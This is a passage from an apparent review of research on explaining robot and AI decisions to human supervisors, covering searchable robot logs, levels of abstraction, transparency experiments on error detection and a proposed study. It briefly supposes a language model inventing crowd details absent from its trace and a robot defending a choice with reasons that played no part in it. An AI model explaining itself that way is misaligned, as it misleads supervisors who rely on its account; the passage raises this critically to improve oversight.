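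The model changes how the robot narrates a route, but a supervisor may want a particular fact from the log. In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) later made the logs searchable by question. Their robots record messages on more than 50 subjects, from battery voltage to speech recognition results, so nobody could look through the logs during a conversation. The program translates a question into a calculation and a set of filters. If someone asks how long it usually takes to escort visitors to the lab, the robot selects its past escort tasks with that destination and averages their times.

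The translation has two stages. A model first labels the words that name a calculation, a quantity, a task, a place or a period. The robot then looks up what each labelled phrase has meant before. Write $C_{\gamma,e}$ for a score that reflects how often the phrase $e$ has had the meaning $\gamma$. The probability of that meaning is its share of the total:

$$p(\gamma \mid e) = \frac{C_{\gamma,e}}{\sum_{\gamma'} C_{\gamma',e}}$$

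Suppose "usual" has meant the average nine times and the longest time once. The robot then gives "average" a probability of 0.9. If the probability that "drop-off" means a delivery is 0.8, the combined score for interpreting "the usual time for a drop-off" as the average time for a delivery is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. When the robot has no stored meaning for a phrase, it asks the user and stores the answer.

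Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions from 20 people. The labelling stage scored 0.84 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels, where 1 is perfect. They then started the robot with no stored meanings and gave it the questions in sequence. At first it had to ask about every phrase, but by the end it interpreted about five out of seven questions correctly without asking. All the questions concerned time and distance, and each made sense on its own. A follow-up such as "And yesterday?" would have been harder, because the robot would have had to fill in the rest from the previous question.

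They also propose "checkable answers", which show how a result was calculated. If the hospital robot reports only that deliveries to the laboratory usually take 74 seconds, the nurse can't check the figure. If it adds that this is the average of 12 deliveries since Monday, all at night, she can see that the figure doesn't apply to visiting hours. She can also tell whether the robot understood her question, which she couldn't do from the number alone.

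### Linked coarse and fine descriptions

Sridharan and Meadows, in *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built the change of level into the robot's own reasoning. They wanted a design that could handle new tasks without new explanation software, and they criticised the route narrator for being written specifically for travelling through buildings.

Their robot has two descriptions of its surroundings. It plans with the coarse one, which contains rooms and whole objects. The fine one divides each room into cells and each object into parts, such as a cup's handle and base. Rules connect the two, so a robot in a cell is also in the room that contains the cell. A refinement mapping also links each coarse step to finer ones, as in the café delivery, but here the robot uses the mapping to act as well as to explain.

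An explanation can vary along three axes. The first is the level of abstraction, which determines whether the robot refers to rooms or cells. Sridharan and Meadows call the other two specificity and verbosity, although both concern how much the robot mentions and so are specificity in the sense used so far. Their specificity is the number of considerations the robot includes in a reason. For example, a robot that took the longer of two corridors could mention only the crowd, or also its energy level, its ability to move safely and its aim of balancing speed with safety. Verbosity is how much of a plan the robot reports, from the last action alone to every action with its conditions and effects.

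To answer a question, the robot follows six steps:

1. It works out what the person is asking.
2. It chooses a position on each axis.
3. It decides what the answer must contain, such as a choice, a reason or the experience behind a belief.
4. It finds the relevant facts in its knowledge, reasoning further if necessary.
5. It turns them into sentences.
6. It uses the person's response to revise the position chosen in step 2.

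The robot keeps to the level of its previous answer unless the question indicates otherwise, so a person who has asked for detail doesn't have to ask again each time.

In the main example, a person asks a simulated robot to describe the plan it carried out. The robot reports that it moved to the study, put a small programming book on the table, picked up a large robotics book, moved to the office and gave the book to the engineer. The person then asks for "a more detailed description". The robot describes the same events again, this time including the cells it passed through in each room. It adds that the programming book had a hard cover and that it picked up the robotics book by the spine.

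The second account doesn't contradict the first, because the two descriptions are linked. But the robot has expanded the whole story, so someone who only wondered how it held the book also has to hear about the cells. In this implementation, a request for more detail moves the explanation along all three axes at once. To get more detail about one part, the person has to ask about that part. If the person asks why the robot went to a particular cell of the study, the robot connects the cell to its purpose by answering that it had to get the robotics book from the table, which is in that cell.

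A request for less detail can produce a description that is shorter but harder to understand. A second simulated robot, which bakes biscuits, first describes its work in terms of a large red mixing bowl and a small yellow ingredient bowl. When asked for a concise and relevant description, it replaces these phrases with internal names such as "bowl5", which would confuse a cook because nothing on the table is labelled bowl5. Only when the person asks it to be more concise still does the robot combine the pouring steps and report that it mixed flour, butter, sugar, cocoa and cornflakes. Combining the steps removes detail that the person could probably do without, so it would have been a better response to the first request.

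The robot can also explain where a belief came from. When a person asks why it believes that an encyclopedia is in the study, it answers that it originally assumed the book was in the library, where books usually are, and later observed it in the study. It then concluded that the book had been in the study from the start. A supervisor can judge such a belief much better after learning what the robot assumed, what it observed and when.

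Sridharan and Meadows ran 10,000 simulated trials with different starting points, goals and questions. In every trial the robot produced a reasonably accurate explanation, meaning one that included most of the objects and properties in a reference answer. Dividing each room into 100 cells instead of four made detailed explanations slower to compute, but they still took a small fraction of the robot's planning time. The trials show that the method is practical on a computer, but because no people took part, they don't show whether a supervisor would find what she was looking for.

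### A dialogue about an old reading

In the hospital, such links can change what the nurse decides to do. Suppose that the robot chooses corridor B at 14:08 and keeps this record of its reasons:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The samples had to arrive within 80 seconds | The delivery order |
| Corridor A would have been too slow | 45 m at 0.5 m/s, predicted 90 s |
| Corridor A was crowded | 11 people, counted by another robot at 14:02 |
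| Corridor B was clear | The robot's own camera at 14:08 |

The crowd reading could realistically come from another machine. In a paper that Veloso attached to her slides, a service robot that finds a hallway blocked informs the other robots, and they plan new routes around it.

The nurse asks why the robot didn't take the shorter corridor. The robot gives her a strategic explanation: "I take the shortest corridor that gets the samples there on time. Corridor A was crowded, so the samples would have been late." This satisfies her, and she decides to ask visitors to keep corridor A free.

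Then she remembers that she walked through corridor A at 14:07 and met nobody. She asks the robot how it knew about the crowd. The robot finds the claim she means in its last answer, follows the link and tells her that another robot counted 11 people there at 14:02, six minutes before it chose its route. She asks what it would have done if the corridor had been empty. The robot calculates that it would have covered the 45 metres in 50 seconds at the 0.9 metres per second it predicts for clear corridors, so it would have taken corridor A.

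She tells the robot what she saw. It can then go back up to the level of its first answer and correct its judgement of the decision: "I chose corridor B because I believed corridor A was crowded. That belief was out of date, and corridor A would have been the better choice." The reason it gives for its choice hasn't changed. If it now claimed to have chosen corridor B for its reliability, it would be defending the decision with a reason that had played no part in it.

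The nurse no longer needs to speak to any visitors. Instead, she tells the robot that if a count is more than a minute old, it should look at the corridor itself before ruling it out. She couldn't have thought of this instruction after the first answer, which didn't mention the age of the reading.

The robot still has to translate her instruction back into its own working terms, and it should tell her the consequences. If looking into corridor A takes five seconds and the corridor is crowded, the trip through corridor B will take 75 seconds in total, which is within the limit. With a limit of 72 seconds, the robot would not have time to look and still use corridor B. It should therefore ask her now what to do when there isn't time to look first, while she is thinking about the problem and nobody is waiting for samples.

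### Explanation as joint work

In most of this dialogue, the nurse retrieves information that the robot has already stored. Some researchers in linguistics, psychology and computer science think this leaves out much of what happens when people explain things to each other. In their view, the explainer and the listener build the explanation together. What needs explaining may not be clear at the start and can change as the listener learns more. The explainer watches for signs of understanding or confusion and adjusts the help they give.

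There is good evidence that watching the listener matters in conversation between people. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych had one person tell another how to build Lego models. When the instructions were on tape, so that the pairs couldn't monitor each other at all, they made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. A robot that gives a long explanation without checking whether the nurse is following is in a similar position to an instructor on tape.

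The hospital dialogue does include some joint construction. The nurse began by asking about a route and ended by asking how old a reading was, which she had no reason to ask at first. She also reported that the corridor was empty, which the robot did not know. A system designed only for drilling down could have shown her the old count, but it could not have used her report.

But if the robot keeps adjusting a jointly constructed explanation until the nurse appears satisfied, it risks settling on whatever she finds convincing, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The robot and the nurse can decide together what to discuss and how to word it, but the contents of the trace have to stay fixed.

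In *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021) also treat explanation as a conversation, and separate two processes within the machine. A social process estimates what the person has understood and what kind of explanation they need. A cognitive process uses this estimate to find suitable causes and alternatives, which the social process then presents. The person compares the result with what they already believe. They may accept it, reject it, ask for a deeper explanation or look for a second opinion, and their reaction starts the next cycle.

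The explanations themselves fall into four main levels, here with invented examples from the hospital.

| Level | What the explanation covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | The system's response to its immediate inputs | I stopped because there was a bed in front of me. |
| Disposition | Its goals, beliefs and memories | I took corridor B because I believed corridor A was crowded. |
| Social | Its beliefs about what others intend | I slowed down because the porter seemed about to cross. |
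| Cultural | What it thinks others expect of it | I kept left because people here pass on that side. |

These levels classify the influences on a decision and, like Li and colleagues' task levels, are separate from the choice of vocabulary.

Dazeley and colleagues build their levels from the bottom up, with reactive explanations as the foundation. They note that psychology textbooks usually explain human behaviour from the top down, starting with social and cultural influences and moving to personal and biological ones, but argue that this order doesn't suit machines, whose decisions start from data. Working from the bottom up is sensible when building a system, since a robot can't explain a belief about a crowd if it has no record of what it detected. A conversation needn't follow the same order. The nurse started with the robot's goal and belief and asked about the reading only when she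 had a reason to doubt it.

Their levels are most useful for finding out what kind of mistake a system made. They discuss a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In principle, such a car might have failed to recognise the person, prioritised staying in its lane for an approaching exit, or predicted that the person would give way. An engineer would have to correct the first mistake in the car's perception, the second in its priorities and the third in its model of other people. Anyone questioning the car would need to move between these possibilities and examine the data behind each one.

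Preliminary findings on the real accident suggested a different cause. The car had detected the pedestrian six seconds before the impact and determined 1.3 seconds before it that emergency braking was necessary, but emergency braking was not enabled. Dazeley and colleagues allow for ordinary faults and incorrect settings alongside their levels, and an explanation system would have to include these too. Otherwise, a long conversation about the beliefs and goals attributed to the car could fail to reveal that emergency braking was not enabled.

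### Language models as the speaking part

A language model makes much of this easier. It can usually work out that "how do you know?" refers to the crowd without a stored plan or a list of phrases, and it can switch from metres per second to "slower than walking pace" on request. But it can also add details that aren't in the trace. If the trace contains only the word "crowded", a model asked for details might produce a believable number of people and time.

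The safeguard suggested for robot narrations, in which a language model only rewords what a conventional program has produced, would also help here. In a dialogue, the model would also have to match the nurse's question to a claim in the record so that the program could retrieve the data linked to that claim. If the link led to no data, the program would return nothing, and the model would have to answer that the robot kept no record.

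Even when the answers are accurate, the ease of a conversation may lead people to rely on a system too much. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations, using decisions about loans. People who used the conversational interface understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, and a version of the conversational interface that used language-model agents made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system. This is a reason for a supervisor to judge an explanatory dialogue by the errors she catches rather than by how well she thinks she understood it.

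### Where the dialogue breaks down

Answers at two levels can disagree when the more abstract level leaves out uncertainty. In Sridharan and Meadows' design, the fine description handles the uncertainty of sensing, and when an outcome is highly probable, the robot records it as certain. It may then state as fact something it would call 95 per cent likely if asked for a probability. A supervisor who hears both answers could reasonably feel misled by the first. Adding "probably" to the abstract answer would avoid this.

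The levels can also disagree because they use data from different times. If the hospital robot explains its choice from the trace but answers questions about the crowd from its current sensor data, the nurse will hear first that corridor A was crowded and then that it contained only two people. Taking both answers from the same stored record prevents this. If a real contradiction remains, the robot should point it out and withdraw the mistaken claim, since the nurse may already have acted on the first answer.

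A more common problem is losing track of what a question refers to. "How old was it?" might refer to the crowd reading or the blood samples. Perera and Veloso's robot asks for help when it finds no stored meaning for a phrase, but nothing prompts it to ask when it confidently picks the wrong one. Repeating the subject in the answer helps. If the robot says "the crowd reading was six minutes old" instead of just "six minutes", the nurse can tell that it wasn't talking about the samples.

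If the robot keeps the same level of explanation from one answer to the next, it may answer a new person at the wrong level. For example, if an engineer has been asking about sensor readings and the nurse asks the next question, the robot will answer her in sensor readings too. It can avoid this by returning to its conceptual starting level whenever it can't tell that the same person is still asking.

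The hardest case is a supervisor who never asks questions. People may be less reluctant to question a machine than a person. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher. But students are there to learn, whereas a nurse with a full ward may accept the first answer that sounds reasonable. In the dialogue about corridor A, the nurse found the old reading only because she happened to walk down the corridor a minute before the robot set off. Otherwise, she would have sent the visitors away, and the robot would have continued to avoid empty corridors.

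Drilling down therefore protects the nurse only against faults she already suspects. For other faults, the robot has to volunteer some detail, and it can use its links to decide which. It could check whether the evidence for each claim behind a decision is old or weak, and whether the decision would change if the claim were false. The count in corridor A meets both conditions, since it was six minutes old and an empty corridor would have reversed the choice. The robot's first answer should have been "Corridor A was crowded six minutes ago, so I took corridor B." This is hardly longer than the original answer and gives the nurse a reason to ask the next question.

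## What experiments with operators and decision-makers found

Mentioning how old the crowd reading is should prompt the nurse to ask about it, but only an experiment can show whether people in her position would ask and decide better as a result. An explanation can please the nurse, make her trust the robot more, help her understand it, or help her catch its mistakes. It can do one of these without the others, so it matters which of them an experiment measures. Researchers measure preference and trust mostly with questionnaires. They test understanding by asking people why the machine acted or what it will do next, and they test error detection by mixing wrong decisions with right ones.

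A supervisor is responsible for the result, so catching errors matters most. But the earlier surveys of explanations that cite goals and beliefs measured which explanations people preferred, and many of the older experiments on expert systems measured acceptance.

### When people look at an explanation

Gregor and Benbasat, in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed experiments, mainly with expert systems and their successors, and found that people want explanations when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they lack a particular piece of knowledge they need to take part in solving the problem. People won't use an explanation that takes too much effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommend that explanations be about the case at hand rather than the system in general, and that they either appear automatically, if they don't get in the way, or sit behind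 a link.

The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* compared explanations that appeared automatically with explanations that users had to request. Its results indicate that having to press even one key may deter people from looking at an explanation.

These findings support the earlier worry that asking for more detail protects the nurse only against faults she already suspects. If the robot takes an ordinary-looking route for a bad reason, none of the three circumstances would prompt her to ask.

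Expertise affects which explanations people choose to read. In one experiment, 146 insolvency professionals, 64 of them partners and managers and 82 less senior staff, used a working expert system on a complex judgement task. While they entered the facts, the system offered general explanations of how the facts related to one another. After its recommendation, it offered explanations of the result, and it could also define terms. The less senior staff made more use of the general explanations and of factual knowledge such as definitions, while the partners and managers made more use of the explanations of the result and of knowledge about procedures.

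Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype adjusted an explanation to a physician's expertise by choosing simpler or more complex concepts. The insolvency experiment suggests that expertise also affects when people want an explanation and what kind of knowledge they want from it. A new nurse might benefit from learning how crowds affect the robot before she sends it anywhere, while an experienced one might only want to know why it just turned left.

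However, a later experiment on managing uninhabited vehicles gives some evidence against leaving the choice of detail entirely to the supervisor. Participants could decide how much of an automated adviser's reasoning to display, but their decisions were no more accurate than with a fixed display. They chose the fuller display on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when the decision was riskier. Supervisors may therefore not ask for more detail when making riskier decisions.

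### What persuades professionals

MYCIN offered physicians a trace of its reasoning, NEOMYCIN a strategy and XPLAIN a justification, but nobody had compared the three types of explanation on the same users. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) did so with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justification changed their attitudes most.

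Ye and Johnson based their comparison on a model of argument. Gregor and Benbasat use the best-known one, by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, to explain why justification persuades. In Toulmin's model, someone who makes a claim may have to supply the data behind it, a warrant that connects the data to the claim, and backing for the warrant. If the hospital robot claims that corridor A would have been too slow, the data are that the corridor was crowded, the warrant is that crowds slow the robot down, and the backing might be the robot's times from past deliveries. A trace can supply the data and the warrant without giving any reason to believe the warrant.

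The result is evidence that strategic explanations are not always the most effective, at least at winning acceptance. It is less relevant to level of abstraction, because an auditor could receive a trace, a strategy or a justification entirely in the language of auditing.

Acceptance is also a doubtful goal for explanations to a supervisor. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A persuasive explanation for a bad recommendation would do the most harm there, because the person would be slow to discover the mistake.

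The dissertation on explanation design found that users were similarly drawn to justifications. Justifications improved users' ratings of the expert system even on qualities they should not have affected, such as ease of use. A supervisor who rates a system as clear and reliable may therefore be reacting to one satisfying justification, so researchers should be careful about treating each questionnaire item as a separate measurement.

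The insolvency professionals also followed the expert system's recommendations more when explanations were available. Among the partners and managers, those who used more explanations of the result followed the recommendations even more closely. But the participants chose what to read, so people who already agreed with the system may have been more willing to read its explanations. Following the system more also did not imply expert performance. The University of Melbourne's *Insolvency & Intelligent Systems Research* page reports that evidence from a series of experiments did not support the expectation that novices could match experts by using an intelligent system.

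### What, why and what next

Researchers who study operators of vehicles and plants usually write about transparency rather than explanation. They ask how much a display should show about an automated agent while it works. Many use the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It adapts a well-known account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is happening, comprehends it and anticipates what will happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that applied the model.

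| Level | What the agent tells the operator | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and plans | I'm taking the samples to the laboratory through corridor B. |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Corridor A is crowded, and the samples have a deadline. |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty | I'll probably arrive ten seconds early. |

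Like Li and colleagues' task levels, these are separate from the choice of vocabulary.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). College students directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle while an agent recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. Each student completed eight missions with Level 1 information, eight with reasons added, and eight with both reasons and predictions added. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of something the agent's calculations didn't include, such as the commander's intent.

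Performance, trust and usability ratings all rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. The students were best at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones when they had all three levels of transparency. The kind of error probably helped, because a person who knows the commander's intent can see that it is missing from the agent's stated reasons. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a nurse who knows that a ward needs its samples brought in by a different door.

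In a replication, Stowers and colleagues separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again highest with the most information, and workload again did not rise, but people took longer to respond. An earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues found that people classified targets more accurately when a display added the accuracy and uncertainty of its sensors, but they took longer and their workload rose. Someone who must stop a robot in front of a hospital bed may not have the extra time.

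Selkowitz and colleagues found that understanding improved in a different setting, where people watched for threats in a virtual landscape while keeping track of a robot that carried a squad's supplies. Each participant used four displays and answered questions about the robot. With all three levels, participants understood the reasons for the robot's actions better than with the first two alone, and predicted its future state better than with either smaller set. They also trusted the robot more. These effects were modest, with differences between displays accounting for 6 to 10 per cent of the variation. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

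A robot's predictions helped people understand why things happened. Knowing that a robot predicts it will run out of battery, for example, may make it obvious why it has turned back. So the best answer to a supervisor who asks why something happened can sometimes be what the robot predicted would happen next.

### When one more fact undid the benefit

The experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that helped people guide a convoy of robotic vehicles, are a reason not to add detail by default. Wright and colleagues gave participants several other tasks at the same time so that they would be tempted to accept its route changes without checking. RoboLeader announced a change with no reason, with a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", or with the reason and the time of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour".

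When people knew little about the alternative route, adding the reason reduced uncritical acceptance and improved their choice of route, without increasing workload. When they were given the time as well, they performed about as they had with no reason. Yet they reported more trust in RoboLeader in both of those conditions than with the reason alone, so choosing a design by reported trust alone would have led to worse performance.

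This result is directly relevant to the hospital robot's improved answer, "Corridor A was crowded six minutes ago", which also adds the age of a report. The 2018 review suggests that people found the time ambiguous and hard to interpret. "1 hour" could mean that the report was an hour old, that the fog would last an hour, or that the convoy would reach it in an hour. "Six minutes ago" can only mean the age of the report, but the nurse still has to judge whether a crowd is likely to last six minutes. Testing both versions of the sentence on nurses would be safer than assuming that the longer one helps.

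In a second experiment, where participants had information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped overall and appeared to hurt people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Likewise, a nurse who can see both corridors on a screen may gain nothing from an explanation about one of them.

### Agreeing more without catching more errors

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment that measured error detection separately. In it, 131 students were each given 200 missions, with 25 seconds per mission. An automated adviser recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles based on travel time, fuel, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain. Its advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants could accept the advice or choose the other vehicle.

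The low-transparency display showed how much importance the adviser gave to each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each factor, along with bar graphs of its calculations. The rain symbol was missing from the graph if the adviser had left out the rain, and the graph contained the wrong number if the adviser had miscalculated the rain's effect. This display is largely a data-level explanation, and a careful reader could find every error in it.

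With high transparency, people accepted more of the right advice, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more. They did not reject more of the wrong advice. The paper summarises such results with two measures from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of right advice that a person accepts, $F$ the share of wrong advice that the person accepts, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

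$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower $c$ means they tend to agree more. Both measures changed in the experiment, as they do for this invented participant with 100 missions.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
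| Correct decisions | 75 | 84 |
| $d'$ | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| $c$ | −0.29 | −0.58 |

The participant makes nine more correct decisions and scores higher on distinguishing right advice from wrong, but accepts ten wrong recommendations in each condition. This is a clear improvement for someone choosing vehicles all day, but no improvement for a supervisor whose main job is to stop the machine when it is wrong.

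The earlier studies that the paper reviews had similar results, and some had worse ones. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and others, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they knew the adviser was not very reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People may not have looked closely at the reasons given by a machine they expected to be right. Supervisors of hospital robots that usually work well would be in the same position.

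About half of the 131 students also learned how confident the adviser was in each recommendation ("highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" 60 per cent). They could use this to decide which advice to doubt, but not to find out what was wrong with it. On the less confident recommendations they rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and overall they did no better than people without this information.

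The same could happen if the hospital robot warned the nurse that a decision was close. She might overrule more close decisions, whether they were good or bad. The warning would be more useful if it included something she could check, such as the speed the robot assumed and the speeds it reached on recent trips.

In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, the system responded to inappropriate trust by telling participants to take their time and check the display. This instruction did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but greater transparency did.

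Other experiments with vehicle missions varied the conditions under which people made decisions. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. The shorter limit made their use of the advice less accurate and increased their workload. Transparency improved accuracy but did not offset the harm from time pressure. This gives a little indirect support to the earlier advice to shorten explanations under time pressure, since people evidently process a detailed display less well in a hurry. But the experiment did not test a shorter explanation, so it can't show that one would have helped.

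In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people normally took longer over high-risk decisions. Greater transparency removed this delay and reduced how often they verified the automation's work, but it did not make their decisions more accurate. The paper presents the faster decisions and reduced checking as benefits. They would be benefits on a routine delivery, but a hospital might prefer its staff to slow down when the samples are irreplaceable.

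### Professionals, and the results as a whole

Because students may use such displays differently from people who do the job, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 nautical navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*. The navigators had to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a dissertation on the same collision-avoidance work, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. This is encouraging because these participants knew the sea and its rules and had their own reasons to question a bad manoeuvre.

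A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments also found that situation awareness and performance tended to improve without extra workload. Results varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had integrated the added information into the main display. By contrast, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in a statistical analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

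The two findings are compatible because most experiments can show some benefit while the average effect remains too uncertain to distinguish from zero, especially when the experiments add different information to different displays. Many of the clearest positive results come from one kind of vehicle task, often with students. They give designers good reason to test a more transparent display before deciding whether to install it.

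### Showing people a model's weights

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a series of experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model. The model used either two or eight features, such as floor area and number of bathrooms, and participants either saw the weight it gave each feature or did not. Its predictions were the same in every condition, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

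People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely when it was good. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as its price for an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers think the extra information probably distracted them from how unusual the apartment was.

This is among the best evidence that understanding a model doesn't always help people catch its errors. It also challenges Langley and colleagues' proposal to test an explanation by whether people can predict the agent's behaviour. Someone who can calculate that the model will add a large sum for a third bathroom may be less likely to notice that the sum is absurd. But the experiment compared showing the weights with not showing them, so it isn't evidence that a conceptual explanation would have worked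 better.

Todd Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people explanations of a music recommender that varied in completeness (how much of the system they covered) and accuracy (how truthfully they described the parts they covered). More complete explanations helped people form a correct picture of the system, and completeness mattered more than accuracy. But when accuracy was very low, people found the explanations more demanding and stopped trusting them. The sample was small and the participants were listeners rather than supervisors, but the result suggests that simple wording is safer than an account simplified until it is no longer true.

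*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) proposes a seven-level scale for how much an explanation helps people work out for themselves how a system behaves and when it fails. The examples of each level below describe a program that judges from camera images whether a corridor is crowded.

| Level | What the person receives | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
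| 1. Surface features | What the system looked at | The important areas of the image |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Images of crowds it recognised |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Images of empty corridors it called crowded |
| 4. Reasoning | How it decides | It calls a corridor crowded if it detects nine or more people |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | It mistook coats on a rack for people |
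| 6. Exploration | A way to try changes | The nurse removes the coats from the image and sees a new result |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to improve the system and its explanations | The nurse marks the coats, and the program corrects its judgement |

Hoffman and colleagues think a table of feature weights does little by itself but can help alongside examples of success and failure. People who saw a model's weights while predicting apartment prices may have needed such examples, since they had no collection of the model's bad predictions to show them where to be careful.

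A Level 5 explanation could describe coats on a rack or report the numbers behind a false detection, because the scale does not measure abstraction or amount of information. Hoffman and colleagues applied it to 34 systems from recent papers and found that many still offered only low-level explanations. The first two raters initially agreed only about 50 per cent of the time, but the raters reached full agreement after discussion and changes to the definitions. The exercise shows that people can learn to use the scale, but it did not test whether higher-level explanations help users catch more errors.

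### Separating level from amount

The transparency experiments don't show whether a supervisor should first get a conceptual explanation, such as one about crowds, or a data-level one, such as a speed in metres per second. Their richer displays contained more facts and sometimes new graphs, so when performance improved, the cause could have been the facts, the graphs or the vocabulary. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, addresses a similar problem by varying the additional information separately from the adviser's recommendation. Experiments could vary the amount of information and its wording separately in the same way.

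*Intelligent Interface Design* (Lamberti and Wallace, 1990) is a field study of how employees solved diagnostic problems with an expert system. According to the related dissertation, *Intelligent-systems design*, the study took place in computer diagnostics at a multinational computer manufacturer. Some questions required people to organise their knowledge in concrete terms and others in abstract terms. Low-skill users were faster than high-skill users on the concrete questions, while high-skill users did better on the abstract ones.

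This contradicts the idea that experts want details and beginners want generalities. It fits NEOMYCIN's abstract explanations, which used concepts such as "characterising feature" that a newcomer might find harder than "severe headache". However, Lamberti and Wallace varied the question itself, not just the wording of the answer. "Concrete" also does not mean the same as "data-level", since a headache is concrete but a matrix of scores is not.

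Sreedharan and colleagues compared a conceptual explanation of a plan's cost with a list of exact costs, but they only asked students which one they preferred. The 2025 loan experiment by He and colleagues measured reliance, but it compared a conversation with a dashboard. No experiment has kept the facts the same, changed the vocabulary, and counted the errors people catch.

Keeping the facts the same is harder than it sounds. "Corridor A would have been late" covers any predicted time over the limit, while "predicted 90 s" specifies one. A researcher could remove this difference by dividing the measurements into bands and giving each band one conceptual name and one numerical label. With a fixed limit of 80 seconds, the messages could look like this:

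| Predicted time in corridor A | Conceptual message | Data-level message |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 70 s | A would be comfortably on time | A: ≤ 70 s |
| Over 70 s, up to 80 s | A would be just on time | A: > 70 s, ≤ 80 s |
| Over 80 s, up to 90 s | A would be slightly late | A: > 80 s, ≤ 90 s |
| Over 90 s | A would be very late | A: > 90 s |

Participants would first learn the bands and take a short test on them. Each message would then have exactly one counterpart in the other vocabulary, so neither group would know more than the other. The researcher would do the same for the number of people in a corridor and the age of the reading.

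In each of the two vocabularies, one group would receive only the decisive fact and another would receive all the facts behind the decision. A fifth group would get the exact numbers, to show what precision adds, and a sixth would get no explanation. Every group should include ward staff and robot engineers in equal proportions, because the best vocabulary may differ between them.

Each participant would supervise 100 simulated deliveries and approve or overrule the robot's choice of corridor, which would be wrong in 25 of them. Some errors would come from a false crowd report, which the participant could check against a view of the corridor. Others would come from an underestimate of the robot's speed, which the participant could notice by comparing predicted trip times with those of earlier trips. Conceptual messages should help more with the false crowd reports, and data-level messages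 more with the speed errors. Combining both kinds of error into a single score could hide this difference and make the two types of message look equally good.

The main result would be the share of wrong choices that people overruled, reported separately from the share of right choices they approved. The researcher would also record decision times and ask participants to predict the robot's route under a new deadline. Questions about trust and preference would come last so they couldn't influence the decisions.

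Let $E$ be the share of wrong choices that a group overrules, with $C$ and $D$ for conceptual and data-level messages and 1 and 2 for the smaller and larger amounts. The average effect of the vocabulary, with the amount held constant, is

$$\frac{(E_{C1} - E_{D1}) + (E_{C2} - E_{D2})}{2}$$

Suppose nurses overruled 60 per cent of the system's wrong choices when shown one conceptual fact and 56 per cent when shown all of them, compared with 52 and 40 per cent for data-level messages. Averaged over both lengths, conceptual messages would improve error detection by 12 percentage points. Showing all the facts instead of one would reduce it by 12 points with data-level messages but only 4 with conceptual ones. A hospital could then give its nurses the short conceptual answer first, knowing how much it gained from the wording and how much from the length.

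## Explaining the work of language-model agents

An agent built on a language model may have thousands of facts to explain, while a robot that chooses between two corridors has only a handful. The agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it search the web, run code or place orders. It receives a goal in ordinary language and works out the steps as it goes. Much of its record is also in ordinary language. The agent writes much of this text itself and can get it wrong, although the language makes its work look easier to supervise than a robot's.

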